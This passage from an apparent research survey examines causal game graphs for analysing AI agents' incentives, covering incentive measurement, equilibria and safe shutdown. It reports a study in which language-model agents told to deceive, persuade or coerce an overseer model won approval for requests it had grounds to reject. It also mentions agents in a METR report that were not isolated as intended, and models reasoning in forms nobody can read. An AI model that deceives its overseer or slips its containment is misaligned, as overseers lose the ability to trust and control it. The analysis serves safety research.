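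*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) proposes counting something as an incentive only if it measurably changes behaviour. Su contrasts this with the approach of Everitt and colleagues, who derive incentives from a graph. The argument starts from the result that if two situations offer an agent the same possible actions and the same payoffs, its best action is the same in both. Promising a bonus in a prompt can therefore affect a rational agent only by changing what it believes, whereas a computing budget or permission to use a tool changes what it can do.

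To measure an incentive, Su changes one such quantity, ℓ, while keeping the others fixed, and calculates

(ΔR / R) / (Δℓ / ℓ)

where R is the value of successfully completed tasks divided by the cost of doing them. If the result is zero, ℓ is not an incentive.

In 240 runs with two language models and 60 tasks, describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. A policy that controlled the resources for each task raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. (In Su's framework, these resources include the size of the model and how long it can think.)

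The second result does not show that the models wanted more resources, because a larger model is more likely to succeed whether or not it wants anything. R fell by about two thirds on these figures, so Su's formula would count the extra resources as an incentive. Kenton and colleagues' definition avoids this problem because it requires the system to change its policy in response to the consequences of its actions.

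The result about prompts matters more for game graphs, since it suggests that a modeller should not add a utility node just because a prompt mentions a reward. The evidence is weak, though, because the models may already have been performing as well as they could, and the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect. Su also reports a much larger simulation, but its agents respond to incentives by design, so it cannot show whether real agents do.

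### Whether agents reach an equilibrium

Agents with different beliefs about the game may never reach an equilibrium, and those that do may reach one that graph-based simplification has removed.

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, studied how language-model agents influence one another. In three of their five settings, an agent asked an overseer, also a language model, to approve a request that the overseer had grounds to reject. Averaged over all models, instructions to deceive the overseer raised the approval rate by 31 percentage points, to persuade it by 19, and to coerce it by 6. Part of each increase may have come from agents with these instructions being able to continue after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended with the overseer's first decision.

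In the report game, a person who knows that the AI is rewarded for approval alone ignores its reports. These overseers did not ignore what they were told. This does not contradict the theory, because they had only a neutral description of the other agent's role, and believing reports can be rational if most senders are honest. The study measures what agents can achieve when someone instructs them to influence others, whereas a game graph is meant to predict whether they have a reason to try.

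One could test such a prediction by adding an arrow to the graph, for example by introducing a penalty for bad work, and checking whether behaviour changes as expected. Ward and colleagues did something similar when they moved the coin in CoinRun, but with a single agent. The studies by Hahm, Su and Smith are relevant to the assumptions behind game graphs but don't test the graphs' predictions.

Another of Smith and colleagues' settings comes closer to a test of equilibrium. Two agents negotiated a meeting time, and failing to agree was worse for both than a compromise. When one agent was told to persuade the other, about a third of the negotiations ended without a meeting, most often because the agent told to persuade had turned down a compromise.

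Negotiations between rational agents can fail even in equilibrium. Suppose each agent either insists on its preferred time or is willing to compromise. Both get 0.5 if both are willing and 0 if both insist. If only one insists, it gets 1 and the other gets 0.25. In one equilibrium, each insists with probability 2/3, so 4/9 of negotiations fail. Alternatively, the agent instructed to persuade may have put no value on a compromise. Failed negotiations alone cannot show whether the agents were out of equilibrium or had payoffs different from those in the model.

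Agents may also find incentives that equilibrium analysis leaves out. Kenton and colleagues describe a type of game in which one agent's choice affects only the other agent's payoff. Suppose a supplier can deliver early or late at no cost to itself, and a buyer has to place an order without knowing which. The buyer earns 1 from a small order. With a large order, the buyer earns 2 if delivery is early and loses 1 if it is late. The supplier gets 3 for a large order and 1 for a small one.

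With the buyer's rule fixed, the supplier has no reason to deliver early, because no path in the graph leads from its delivery to its own payoff. But a supplier known for early delivery will receive large orders. An AI system that deals with the same buyer many times could learn this, although the graph of a single deal shows no such incentive. Kenton and colleagues assume that agents do not reason this way, so their procedure would misclassify the supplier's decision as a chance event. They leave open which agents learn to influence others through their decision rules.

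Testing one agent at a time while holding the others' observed behaviour fixed avoids assuming equilibrium, but it would miss the supplier's incentive.

### When almost every incentive is possible

In a small game, a missing arrow can rule out an incentive. An AI agent with access to email, files and the web can learn from and affect so many things that a cautious modeller would have to draw nearly every arrow. The tests would then rule out few incentives, a result that may be correct but is not very useful.

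Adding arrows does not always add incentives, though. If we add every possible arrow to the hiring game but no variables, the algorithm can observe temperament, so a degree no longer gives it any information about how hard an applicant works. The signalling pattern disappears, and the algorithm no longer relies on the workers' rule.

Hidden information keeps incentives such as signalling possible, and Rauba and colleagues expect AI systems to have plenty of it. They doubt that better technology will remove it, because models may do more of their reasoning in a form that nobody can read. The objection that graph tests are uninformative is therefore hardest to answer for AI systems that delegate work to one another.

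Designers can make the tests more useful by restricting what each agent can observe and affect. They then know that certain arrows are absent from the graph because they blocked those connections themselves. However, the conclusions hold only while the restrictions work, and the agents in METR's report were not isolated as intended.

A positive test also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. Carey considers this an important limitation, because safety often depends on exactly how one variable responds to another. For example, his conditions for safe shutdown concern probabilities and expected utilities, which a graph doesn't specify.

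In some cases even unlimited experiments cannot determine the strength of an incentive, because several incentives are defined by comparing what happened with what would have happened to the same person after a different decision. Suppose a recommender shows each user one of two posts, and half of the users who see either post click on it. Perhaps the same half of users would click on either post, so the choice of post makes no difference to anyone. Or perhaps each user would click on exactly one of the two, so the choice matters for everyone. If each user can see only one post, an experiment that assigns posts at random gives the same click rates in both cases. Carey suggests making further assumptions about which variables are independent, or defining incentives in ways that are easier to test.

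He also recommends starting from a safety problem and using graphs where they help, instead of developing incentive concepts first and then looking for applications. If people want AI systems to explain their decisions, for example, response incentives can show which observations would influence an optimal system, but not how much each would influence it or whether the system can report its reasons.
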